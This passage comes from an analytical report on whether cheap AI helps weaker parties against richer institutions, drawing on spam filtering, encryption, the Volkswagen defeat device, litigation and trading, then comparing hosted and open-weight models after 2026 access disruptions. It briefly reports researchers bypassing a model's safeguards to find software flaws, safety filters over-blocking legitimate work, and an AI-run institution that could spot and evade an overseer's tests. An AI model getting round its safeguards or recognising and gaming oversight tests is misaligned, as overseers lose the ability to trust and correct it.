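Cheap computation can help the weaker side, but a richer opponent can buy it too. Whether the gap between them shrinks depends partly on how quickly the returns to extra computation diminish. With one attempt each, a model that succeeds 50% of the time leads one that succeeds 20% of the time by 30 percentage points. With ten independent attempts each and a perfect way to check the answers, the lead shrinks to 11 points, and with twenty it shrinks to about 1. A patient who only has to find the clause that covers a treatment may therefore catch up with the insurer, even if the insurer spends as much on computation.

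The bank supervisor can't count on this, because a bank that tries many ways of hiding risk may need only one to work. Repeated attempts favor whichever side needs only one success and can recognize it, and sometimes that side is the overseer. For example, a journalist looking for one refusal letter that gives no reason can run a cheap model over all 4,000 letters several times and read whatever it flags.

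Deadlines also matter. Longer reasoning and search take time because each step depends on earlier ones, while repeated attempts can run at the same time for anyone with enough computers. A laptop that takes a minute per draft would need almost 17 hours to write 1,000 drafts, but a company could rent enough machines to finish in a few minutes. Waiting can also save money. On a set of competition math problems, Gundlach and colleagues found that a $0.10 run performed about as well as a $1 run from three months earlier. A regulator reviewing old trades may be able to wait three months, but a patient with an urgent appeal can't.

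Finally, each side has to divide its budget between its cases. An agency with $100,000 for 50,000 appeals can spend $2 on each, so a claimant who spends $4 on one appeal uses twice as much computation on it as the agency. The agency could save its money for the few appeals that might set a precedent, but it would still spend little on most claimants' appeals.

By contrast, a supervisor with $10 million for 100 banks can spend only $100,000 on each, so a bank that spends $1 million on its own case outspends it ten to one. In the contest formula used earlier, with r at 1, the supervisor would win only 9% of the time if strength rose in proportion to computation. If strength rose with the square root of computation, the bank would be only about three times as strong, and the supervisor would win 24% of the time. Once the supervisor has paid to develop a test that exposes a hidden risk at one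 bank, it can also run that test cheaply at the other 99.

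## Earlier contests between poorly and well equipped sides

Long before language models existed, people faced richer or better equipped opponents, as a supervisor who can't match a bank's spending does today. Email users held off spammers with simple software, and a small university team exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating. But companies that frequently go to court still tend to beat people who go once, and stock traders keep paying for speed that helps them only if they are faster than other traders.

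### Spam filters

In the early 2000s a spammer could send millions of emails for almost nothing, while a recipient had one home computer. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, showed that the recipient could sort the mail with simple statistics. The filter counts how often each word appears in the owner's spam and in their real mail. If an email contains two words with spam probabilities p and q, the combined probability is

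pq/(pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

If one word in an email is 90% likely to mean spam and another is 80% likely, a filter that combines them gives the email a 97% chance of being spam. Adding a word that is only 10% likely to mean spam lowers the result to 80%, so a spammer could try to get through by padding a sales pitch with innocent words. But every filter learned from its owner's mail, so the spammer didn't know which words would lower the score for a particular dentist or accountant.

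In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham reports that his spam filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no real mail. A research filter from 1998 caught 92% of spam and wrongly blocked 1.16% of real mail, which may explain why few people had adopted statistical filtering earlier. Graham was testing his own software, but he also reports that even the simplest statistical filters caught 99% of spam and that most new open-source filters used the same method, so people who couldn't program could have one too.

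Older filters that looked for exact copies of known spam had done much worse than statistical filters. Graham explains that spammers added random text to each copy, and switched to another kind of random text whenever the filters learned to ignore the first. To get past statistical filters, spammers misspelled words, put their text into pictures and sent mail from other people's hijacked computers.

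Large mail providers then took over most of the work, because they had more data. Suppose a spammer sends the same advertisement to a million accounts at one provider. If one recipient in 10,000 reports it, the provider has 100 reports and can remove the other copies, many of them unread. A filter on a home computer has only its own copy to go on. Providers can also refuse mail from senders with a bad record, which a single recipient can't do effectively. Simple filters were good enough for several years, and after that recipients kept their advantage by relying on much more powerful companies that read their mail.

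### Strong encryption

The gap in resources is larger when a private citizen wants to keep a message from a state. A common kind of encryption uses a 128-bit key, which has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about five trillion years, on average, to find the right key. A state with a thousand such machines would still need about five billion years. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work while adding almost none for the user, so a state can't break the encryption by spending more unless someone finds a flaw in the mathematics or in the software that applies it.

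States therefore find ways around encryption. In 2013 FBI agents arrested Ross Ulbricht, who ran the online drug market Silk Road, while he was logged in to his laptop in a public library. They didn't have to break its encryption because he had already unlocked it.

Phones have a different weakness because their passcodes are short. A six-digit passcode has only a million possible values, and a machine that tried twelve a second would get through them in a day. The phone prevents this by limiting the number of guesses, so its owner depends on the phone's software as well as on the encryption. In 2016 the FBI asked a court to make Apple remove those limits from an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. It dropped the request after an outside company sold it another way to unlock the phone.

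From 2018 the FBI also secretly ran Anom, a company that sold encrypted phones to criminals, and received copies of their messages. A longer encryption key would likewise do little to help a journalist protect a source whose phone was already compromised.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

In November 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, asked for bids to test diesel cars on American roads. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) recall in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* that their team at West Virginia University proposed a budget of about $194,000, with several options, and received about $69,000. CarAdvice's *How a university team revealed Volkswagen's emissions testing defeat device in 2014* cites a Reuters estimate of $50,000, but the team's figure is probably more reliable. The work required more than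 either sum could buy, because it also used engine laboratories and experienced staff that the university already had.

European tests had shown that diesel cars emitted more on the road than in the laboratory. The nonprofit wanted to show European legislators that cars built for the stricter American limits were cleaner, and nobody was looking for fraud. The team put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on five routes, including a Los Angeles highway, city streets and a mountain road. It also drove one of them nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. The California regulator's laboratory tested two of the cars on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place. The team used one of these cars to confirm that its portable equipment agreed with the laboratory's.

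*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) labels the cars only A, B and C. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two high emitters as Volkswagens. The table compares their nitrogen oxide emissions with the legal limit.

| Car | In the laboratory | On the five routes |
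|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | Not tested | At or below the limit, except for about 10 times on the mountain road |

The laboratory tests followed published patterns of speeding up and slowing down. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, Volkswagen's software recognized these patterns and cleaned the exhaust properly only during a test. Regulators with far better equipment than the university's could repeat their tests for years, and the cars would still pass. This method couldn't work on the road test, because the software would have had to clean the exhaust during ordinary driving, which the law already required.

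Volkswagen kept adapting, and in 2014 its engineers added a feature that used the steering wheel's angle to recognize a laboratory test more reliably, since a car on rollers doesn't turn corners. They installed it in cars that people already owned and told regulators the update would improve durability and emissions.

The university's $69,000 study found the discrepancy but didn't prove that Volkswagen had cheated. Thompson and colleagues warned against generalizing from three cars, and for more than 18 months Volkswagen employees offered regulators innocent technical explanations. The regulators ran their own tests and asked increasingly specific questions. Volkswagen confessed only after they made clear that they would use their power to keep its 2016 diesel models off the market. The company later agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties, on top of settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion.

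### Going to court once or a thousand times

In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, Galanter (1974) argues that courts can treat both sides equally and still favor one of them. He distinguishes "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, from "repeat players", who handle many similar cases, have little at stake in any one of them and have the resources to pursue their long-term interests. An injured driver is usually a one-shotter, and the driver's insurer is a repeat player. The insurer wrote the contract, knows how the court works and can take a risk in one case because its results will average out over many.

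The most important advantage of a party that is often in court is that it can choose which cases set precedents. Suppose an insurer expects 1,000 similar claims of $10,000 each, and one claimant has an unusually strong case. If a ruling for that claimant would make everyone else ten percentage points more likely to win, it would cost the insurer about $1 million. The insurer can therefore offer this claimant $40,000 to settle. The claimant gets four times what the claim is worth and has little reason to refuse, but the other 999 never get the ruling. The insurer can then take a weak claim to court and obtain a ruling in its own favor.

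Galanter cites research on American car manufacturers, which had a similar incentive in disputes with their dealers. A manufacturer could afford to spend $40,000 worth of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because it wanted a favorable interpretation of the law. It could settle whenever the facts favored the dealer. Most dealers wanted money more than a precedent, so the manufacturers largely controlled which cases reached the courts.

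*Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, by Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer, describes this explanation as essentially structural. The result depends heavily on the parties' positions, and a one-shotter, who rarely goes to court, remains in that position even with an excellent lawyer. An excellent AI model would have the same limitation.

Galanter called his argument speculative, but later research mostly fits it. *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* reviews studies in which governments generally did better than businesses, and businesses better than individuals. Well-organized repeat players also won more often in the federal appeals courts between 1925 and 1988.

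Win rates are an awkward test of the theory, though. Suppose a company has 50 strong cases and 50 weak ones, and a fair judge would decide each on its merits. If the company settles 40 of the weak ones, it will win 50 of the remaining 60, or 83%. It would win that often because it chose well which cases to settle, whether or not it had better lawyers. *A Classic at 25* argues more broadly that success in court has relatively little to do with why the "haves" do so well in social life. An employer that never gets sued, for example, may have more power over its staff than one that wins every case.

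One-shotters, people who rarely go to court, can remove part of their disadvantage by sharing information. Galanter mentions that settlements in car-accident cases served as a kind of precedent because claimants' lawyers told each other about them. A shared database of settlements might help the next claimant more than a stronger AI model would, though a company could respond by paying people to keep their settlements secret.

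### The race for speed in stock trading

Suppose a trading firm offers to sell shares in a fund for $100.00 in New York, and a price change in Chicago makes them worth $100.05. The firm will try to cancel its offer before somebody accepts it. If five equally fast firms also see the news, they will try to buy the shares, and the exchange will handle whichever message arrives first. The seller has only a one in six chance of cancelling in time, whereas a firm slightly faster than all the others would win every time.

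*The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) gives examples of what firms will pay for faster trading, including a privately built $300 million cable that shortened the trip between Chicago and New York by a few milliseconds (thousandths of a second). *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Cramton, Budish and Shim, 2015) examines price differences between a Chicago futures contract and a New York fund that track the same share index. These differences typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 but only 7 by 2011. Competition had raised the speed a firm needed to profit from these opportunities but hadn't made them smaller or less common. The race can therefore go on indefinitely, with each firm buying faster equipment to keep up with its rivals.

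Cramton and colleagues propose changing the market's rules instead of having firms compete on speed. An exchange would collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and process them together at a single price. A firm one millisecond faster than its rivals would benefit only if the news arrived in the last millisecond of the period, which is 1% of the time. Even then, it would have to outbid any other firm that had seen the news in time, so the old offer would no longer go cheaply to the first firm to respond.

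Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, later measured how much is at stake in races between high-frequency traders. Ordinary market data show only completed trades and posted offers, so the researchers used exchange messages that also recorded failed attempts. In the shares of the UK's 100 largest listed companies, there was about one race per minute per share. Most lasted millionths of a second, and six firms accounted for over 80% of the wins and losses. The average race was worth very little, but together the races cost investors about 0.005% of everything they traded, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. The researchers estimated the worldwide stakes at around $5 billion a year.

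A pension fund that loses 50 pence at a time can't sensibly buy its own cable. It would gain much more from a new rule, but the exchanges would have to adopt it. Budish, Lee and Shim, in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, argue that exchanges compete away most of their profit on trading fees and make money by selling faster connections, so they have little reason to end the race for speed. AI companies that sell models to both sides of a dispute might have a similar interest in each side wanting a better model.

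### What helped the weaker side

The weaker side did best where it could run a cheap test that the opponent couldn't foresee. Carder and colleagues suggest that regulators use "surprise" driving patterns or replace the patterns periodically. If a manufacturer's software can recognize 90% of possible tests and a regulator picks ten at random, there is a 65% chance that the software will miss at least one. An auditor could similarly use a cheap model to write hundreds of varied but realistic benefit applications and see how an agency's software handles them.

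Shared tools also helped, because people without much money or skill could use what others had built and checked. But opponents can study a shared tool too, as spammers did with the filters that looked for exact copies. Encryption avoids this problem because the method can be public and only the key has to stay secret. Graham's method was also public, but what each filter had learned stayed on its owner's computer. Watchdog groups could similarly share a program for auditing agencies while each chose its own test cases.

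Where only relative strength matters, giving the weaker side better tools mostly leads the stronger side to buy better ones too. A rule that limits how much an advantage helps can work better. Page limits do this in court, and processing orders in batches would do it in stock trading. In the contest formula used earlier, such a rule lowers decisiveness. But the weaker side rarely writes the rules, and Galanter's repeat players can pay for lobbying as well as lawsuits.

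Finally, a discovery may achieve little unless a third party can penalize the losing side. Email providers could cut off a sender, and regulators could stop Volkswagen from selling cars. As part of its settlement, Volkswagen had to test its own cars with the type of portable equipment that had exposed it. The third party isn't always on the citizen's side. In Britain, for example, a court can imprison someone who refuses to hand over an encryption key, which can give the authorities access to data they couldn't decrypt themselves.

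### Famous victories are a biased sample

The Volkswagen story is encouraging, but it is famous because such successes are unusual. If 100 small teams each investigated a different cheating company, and each had a 5% chance of exposing it, about five would succeed. People would hear mainly about those five, and anyone who judged by them would think that small teams usually win.

Even the West Virginia team was helped by luck, since two of its three cars happened to be Volkswagens. If it had tested three cars like the BMW, it would probably have reported that American diesels were fairly clean, as the nonprofit expected. Volkswagen had been selling cars with the software since model year 2009, about five years before the measurements became public and almost seven before it confessed.

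The research on courts avoids much of this problem because it includes ordinary defeats as well as famous victories. The stronger side also comes out ahead more consistently in this research than in the other evidence. This is a reason to expect a typical citizen with a modest tool to do worse than the Volkswagen case suggests, at least against a repeat player.

### How AI may break the analogy

Stronger sides used to adapt slowly. Volkswagen, for example, added its steering-wheel feature about five years after the first cars went on sale. An AI-run institution might notice an overseer's new test and change its behavior overnight. Spending a month designing a test makes sense if it will work for five years, but hardly if it will work for only a week. AI can also help the overseer write new tests, so the result may depend on which side adapts faster. The capability gap could then matter more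 than it did for the West Virginia team.

Some methods should still work when the other side adapts faster. A random sample of an agency's past decisions remains useful, provided the records are complete, because the agency can't go back and change how it behaved. A page limit also applies no matter how quickly a model can write.

AI could also let an institution handle every case at once. Galanter notes that a repeat player "can't fight every case", and this has protected people with small claims. Suppose a company receives 10,000 complaints and its lawyers have time to contest 500. It has to pay, settle or ignore the rest, so some of those people get their money. With AI, the company might contest all 10,000 and still pay generously to settle the few that could set a precedent against it. Phone owners could lose a similar protection. Breaking into one suspect's phone used to take specialists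 and money, but an AI system that finds software flaws might make it affordable to break into thousands.

The weaker side also gains some of this ability. The rise in AI-written lawsuits suggests that many more people can now write a complaint, although the fake public comments show that a well-funded campaign can also produce text in bulk. Email providers gained an advantage from seeing everyone's spam at once, and an agency or insurer already has the same advantage because every case passes through its own systems. Claimants usually see one case each, so they would have to pool their records before even a very good model could find patterns across cases.

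## Choosing between a hosted frontier model and one under independent control

A legal aid office with clients' letters, a newsroom with leaked documents and a regulator with bank files must each decide where to run the AI that reads them. They can use a frontier model through its developer's service, run an open-weight model on rented machines, or run a small model on their own computer. The developer's service usually offers the most capable model for the least effort, but the developer or a government can restrict it or shut it off.

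### How the three options compare

| | Hosted frontier model | Open-weight model on rented machines | Small model on the office's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Usually the highest | Often close on routine work, some months behind on hard work | Anything from nearly as good to useless, depending on the task |
| Cost | Rises with use | Mostly fixed while the machines run | Low once the office has bought the machine |
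| Confidentiality | The developer receives the material | The machines' owner may be able to read it | The material stays in the office |
| Repeatability | Ends when the developer retires the version | Lasts as long as the office keeps the files | Lasts as long as the office keeps the files |
| Staff | Someone to test the answers | Also someone to run the servers | Also someone to maintain and secure the machine |
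| Continuity | Depends on the developer and on governments | The office can move to another provider | Depends on the office's own equipment |

A legal aid office has many cases and few staff, so it needs a tool that is easy to run. But some of its clients' letters describe domestic violence or immigration problems that it can't risk disclosing. A newsroom may need a lot of computation for one investigation and almost none for months afterwards, which makes renting attractive. If a source could go to prison, though, the newsroom may not want any outside company to hold the documents, because a court could order the company to hand them over. Yet a local model on a laptop that is easy to steal may protect the source less well than a developer's servers.

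A regulator may have to show a court, years later, how it reached a finding, so it needs a model version that does not change. Changing the model can also distort the finding. If an auditor estimates the share of faulty decisions from a checker's flags, and a new version raises more false alarms than the one the auditor tested, the estimate will be wrong.

### Access lost and restricted in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic says that several less capable models could find the same flaws.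 The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day, ending a 19-day suspension.

The suspension covered only Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, and few offices can have depended on a model that was three days old. But the order took effect without notice, and it would have done far more harm after a year of use. When the service came back, a new safety filter flagged harmless programming requests more often and passed blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Android Authority (2026) reports that Anthropic then planned to move Fable 5 from ordinary subscriptions to paid credits, which could disrupt a small charity's budget.

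Federal agencies had already lost access to Claude that spring, after President Trump told them on February 27 to stop using Anthropic's models. Anthropic had sought assurances from the Pentagon that the military wouldn't use the models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, PBS reports. The State Department switched its internal chatbot, StateChat, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the older GPT-4.1. According to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026), this moved the end date of the chatbot's training data from June 2025 back to May 2024, and staff who had built custom assistants on Claude had until March 6 to move them. The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* calls GPT-4.1 outdated, but neither outlet reports a test of how the change affected StateChat's answers.

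A court paused the directive on March 26, and GSA (2026), the agency that buys technology for the government, restored Anthropic's models to its platforms. But the directive's effects continued, and on April 29 the software company UiPath changed the default model in its assistant for public-sector customers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-4o (UiPath, *Autopilot release notes*, 2026). State and local governments could still use Claude, but they had to switch it back on.

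Running an open-weight model would not protect an agency from an order of this kind, because the agency has to obey a ban wherever the model runs. It would protect a charity or newsroom from a suspension like Fable 5's, since a developer can't recall a file that somebody has already downloaded.

OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers use GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that safety checks may also stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work that doesn't seem related to cybersecurity. A newsroom examining spyware found on a reporter's phone could therefore get less help than the model can give. OpenAI's published cybersecurity scores may not reveal this, because they came from a version with fewer restrictions than the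 ordinary one.

Restrictions like these can create a capability gap that spending more won't close. If a bank is approved to use the full model to test its own systems and its auditor isn't, the auditor has a weaker tool even though both pay for the same service.

### Scheduled retirements

Developers also shut down older models to make room for new ones. The dates below come from OpenAI's retirement schedule and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Other companies that offer the same models may keep them available longer.

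| Model | Notice given | Shutdown | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 30, 2026 | November 30, 2026 | 2 months |
| GPT-5 | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-4.1 | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 3 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 23, 2026 | January 22, 2027 | 2 months |

Experiments described earlier in this report used these four models, and researchers may be unable to repeat those experiments exactly after the shutdowns. The list also includes the model that the State Department gave up in March and the one that replaced it.

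OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. But its schedule allows only three months for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with no reason given. Some developers may be able to keep using a retired model by arranging dedicated capacity through OpenAI's sales team.

OpenAI is also closing the service that lets customers train their own versions of its models. Existing customers can't start new training after January 6, 2027, and the versions they already have will stop working when OpenAI retires the underlying model. Specialized training made small document checkers as accurate as much larger models, so an office that wants to train a checker on its own files has good reason to start from an open-weight model.

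### The case for user-controlled agents

A host may also have interests that conflict with the user's. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) distinguishes platform agents, which the big technology companies control, from agent advocates, which act only for the user. A shopper who dislikes a search engine's suggestions can look elsewhere, but one who lets a platform's agent do the shopping may never see the alternatives. The platform can then favor its own products or those of companies that pay it. Switching to a rival's agent also gets harder, because it wouldn't have the platform agent's years of knowledge about the user.

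An agent advocate could compare sellers, block tracking and help many users act together. A small company could build one by sending requests to a closed model, but Kapoor and colleagues call this "too fragile a foundation" because the developer may change its strategy. They consider open-weight models essential but not sufficient, because access to the most capable models, including open ones, still depends on the decisions of technology executives and, for Chinese models, the Chinese Communist Party. Kapoor and colleagues call this position "unstable". They want democratic governments to provide public models and affordable computation, and competition regulators to stop platforms from blocking outside agents.

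One proposal for achieving parity is to let users tell their agents to deal only with agents of the same capability level, which would avoid the losses that weaker agents suffer in bargaining. This would work only if companies agreed to use a weaker agent with customers whose own agents are weaker, and a company with no competitors would have little reason to agree.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that companies building agent advocates would face the same temptation to profit from their users, that many people may prefer a platform's convenience, and that earlier attempts to decentralize the internet often failed. No one knows how to guarantee that an agent is loyal, either. Kapoor and colleagues reply that agents can weaken platforms' hold on users by working across several services at once.

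The events of 2026 support their warning that access is fragile. They mainly expect platforms to cut off agents that threaten their revenue, but the US government caused the interruptions to Fable 5 and StateChat, and OpenAI restricted Astra because of the danger of cyberattacks. Public models might face similar pressures, since a government that funds a model can also restrict the next version.

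They also wrote that running agent advocates on people's own devices was "likely to be technically infeasible for some time". This is now only partly true. In Liu's tests of agents that book and buy things, Gemma 4 31B succeeded 82% of the time. Compressed to four bits per parameter, it takes up about 16 GB and fits on a personal computer with 32 GB of memory, though the compression might lower its score. Qwen3.5-0.8B, which would fit on almost any phone, succeeded 2% of the time. A well-equipped home user can run a fairly competent agent for simple purchases, but most people can't yet do so on the device they already own. Small models have also been easier for dishonest sellers to fool.

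### Switzerland's public model

Apertus is the kind of public model that Kapoor and colleagues have in mind. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, develop it with the national supercomputing center. They publish its training data, code and parameters, so outsiders can inspect how they built it. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, under a license that lets anyone run and modify them. At four bits per parameter, the smaller version takes up about 4 GB and the larger one 35 GB.

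This openness limits the data the developers can use. They leave out restrictively licensed material and websites whose owners have opted out, including pages collected before the owners did so. Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* cites an engineer at Artificialy, a company that builds tools with Apertus, who estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out in September 2025. Version 1.5 improved on nearly every benchmark, and its smaller model follows instructions better than all the models the developers compared it with. But its larger model remains well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, math and reasoning.

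The Swiss canton of Ticino is introducing Apertus on its own systems to translate administrative documents. According to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*, these documents are often confidential and involve languages such as Italian, German, Romanian and Ukrainian. The cantonal migration office benefits most, because it handles personal documents in many languages. Artificialy, which has a commercial interest in the model, says Apertus did particularly well in its internal translation tests, but Swissinfo gives no scores.

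A chatbot that answers questions about the city of Zurich provides better evidence. The digital agency Liip (2026) runs the main version on GPT-4o mini, which Microsoft hosts in Europe. A second version uses the larger Apertus 1.0 model, which the hosting company Infomaniak has run since April 2026. Both search the same official web pages. Liip collected more than 39,000 conversations on the main version and 3,400 on the second.

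| Liip's measure | GPT-4o mini | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 81% | 82% |
| Good answers | 72% | 55% |
| Faithfulness to the sources (0 to 1) | 0.79 | 0.50 |

The two models give acceptable answers equally often, but GPT-4o mini gives about 170 more good answers per 1,000 questions. The faithfulness score falls when a model refuses to answer although the sources contain the answer, so Apertus's score of 0.50 doesn't mean that it invented half of what it wrote. Apertus answered a question about the rules for a waste dump in detail, with phone numbers and sources, while GPT-4o mini said it couldn't provide specific rules. But Apertus gave a figure from 2013 when asked for Zurich's population. Liip later found that this was partly because the search software hadn't selected the newest page.

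These are Liip's own product measures, and the two versions mostly received different questions. In one controlled test, both models answered the same 20 questions acceptably, but a model that fails 10% of the time could still pass such a test fairly often. GPT-4o mini was a cheap model from 2024, not a frontier model, so the gap between Apertus and the best hosted models is probably larger on hard questions. Liip says version 1.5 gives more useful answers but still trails commercial models in faithfulness. As of September 2026, Liip hadn't used Apertus for any client.

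### A year's costs at a legal aid office

Suppose a legal aid office uses AI on 12,000 cases a year, and each case requires the model to read 100,000 tokens and write 10,000. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives a price for its newest frontier model of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so each case costs $1.20. The expected cost for the year is

running costs + (cases × mistake rate × harm per mistake) + (chance of an outage × cost of the outage).

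The other figures are illustrative assumptions:

- Staff time costs $10,000 a year for the hosted model, $40,000 for the rented machines and $20,000 for the office's own machine.
- The rented machines cost $30,000 a year and the office's own machine costs $3,000.
- After staff have checked the answers, harmful mistakes remain in 1% of cases with the frontier model, 1.5% with the open-weight model and 3% with the small one. Each costs someone $300.
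- In a month without the model, staff do 1,000 cases by hand at an extra $40 each. The chance of such a month is 20% for the hosted model and 5% for the others.

| | Hosted frontier model | Rented machines | Own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running costs | $24,400 | $70,000 | $23,000 |
| Harmful mistakes | $36,000 | $54,000 | $108,000 |
| Risk of a month without service | $8,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
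| Total | $68,400 | $126,000 | $133,000 |

The frontier model costs least because it makes fewer mistakes, but this result depends mainly on the small model's mistake rate. If that rate were 1.2% instead of 3%, the small model would cost slightly less than the frontier model. The rate could plausibly be that low for routine work such as summarizing letters, but probably not for complicated benefits questions.

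The hosted service would still be the cheapest option, at $100,400, even if it were certain to fail for a month. The rented machines would become cheaper only if the outage cost more than about $424,000, instead of $40,000. That could happen if clients lost their homes because the office missed court deadlines.

The choice can also reverse if the hosted model costs more than $6 a case, because the rented machines would then cost less. Claude Fable 5.1 cost $7.48 per test on the SNAP questions, so an office that used an expensive model for every case over a long time could easily exceed $6 a case.

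Mistakes hurt clients more than they hurt the office. A director who compared only the costs to the office, $32,400 for the hosted model and $25,000 for the small one, might choose the small one even though it does clients more harm.

The office therefore needs to measure mistake rates on its own cases. To distinguish reliably between rates of 1% and 3%, it would have to test each model on nearly 800 cases. It could save work by giving both models the same cases and having staff read only those where the answers differ in substance, because mistakes that both models make don't affect the difference between their mistake rates.

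### Combining local and hosted models

An office doesn't have to use one model for everything. Suppose 9,000 of the 12,000 cases are routine, and the small model is as accurate as the frontier model on those. For its error rate to average 3% overall, the small model would have to be wrong in 9% of the 3,000 hard cases. If the office kept the routine cases on its own machine and sent the hard ones to the frontier model, the total cost would be about $76,100, which is $7,700 more than using the frontier model for everything, mainly because the office would have to maintain two systems. In return, three quarters of its cases would stay in the office.

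The office also has to sort the cases correctly. If it sent one in ten of the hard cases to the small model by mistake, there would be about 24 more harmful errors a year, costing $7,200. Sorting by type of case, such as sending every overpayment dispute to the frontier model, is easier to check than using the small model to identify the cases it can handle.

Some cases are both hard and confidential. In 500 such cases, the small model would make about 45 harmful mistakes and the frontier model about 5. The office could ask clients for permission to use the hosted model, but removing names may not be enough if the facts of the case identify someone. A lawyer should probably handle the rest without relying on the small model's answer.

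A fallback model makes an outage much cheaper. If the office that uses only the frontier model spent $5,000 a year to keep an open-weight model ready with another provider, a month's outage would cost about $1,500 in extra mistakes instead of $40,000 in staff time. The expected total would fall from $68,400 to about $65,700, ignoring the small cost of running the fallback during the outage.

The fallback should come from a different company. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to another Anthropic model, which wouldn't have helped a federal agency in March. The office also has to test the fallback in advance. When UiPath changed its default model, it warned that processes tuned for Claude might behave differently on GPT-4o, and its *Autopilot chat release notes* recommend checking the critical ones. Liip's software makes testing easier because it can swap the model without changing the search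 system or documents. An office could keep a few hundred past cases with known answers and run them through both models whenever either changes.

A newsroom could divide its work by source, using a frontier model for published company accounts and a local one for leaked documents. A regulator could have a frontier model design tests with invented bank data, then run those tests on the real files using its own machines. Customers' records would never reach the frontier model, and if the tests were ordinary programs, the regulator could keep using them after the developer retired the model.
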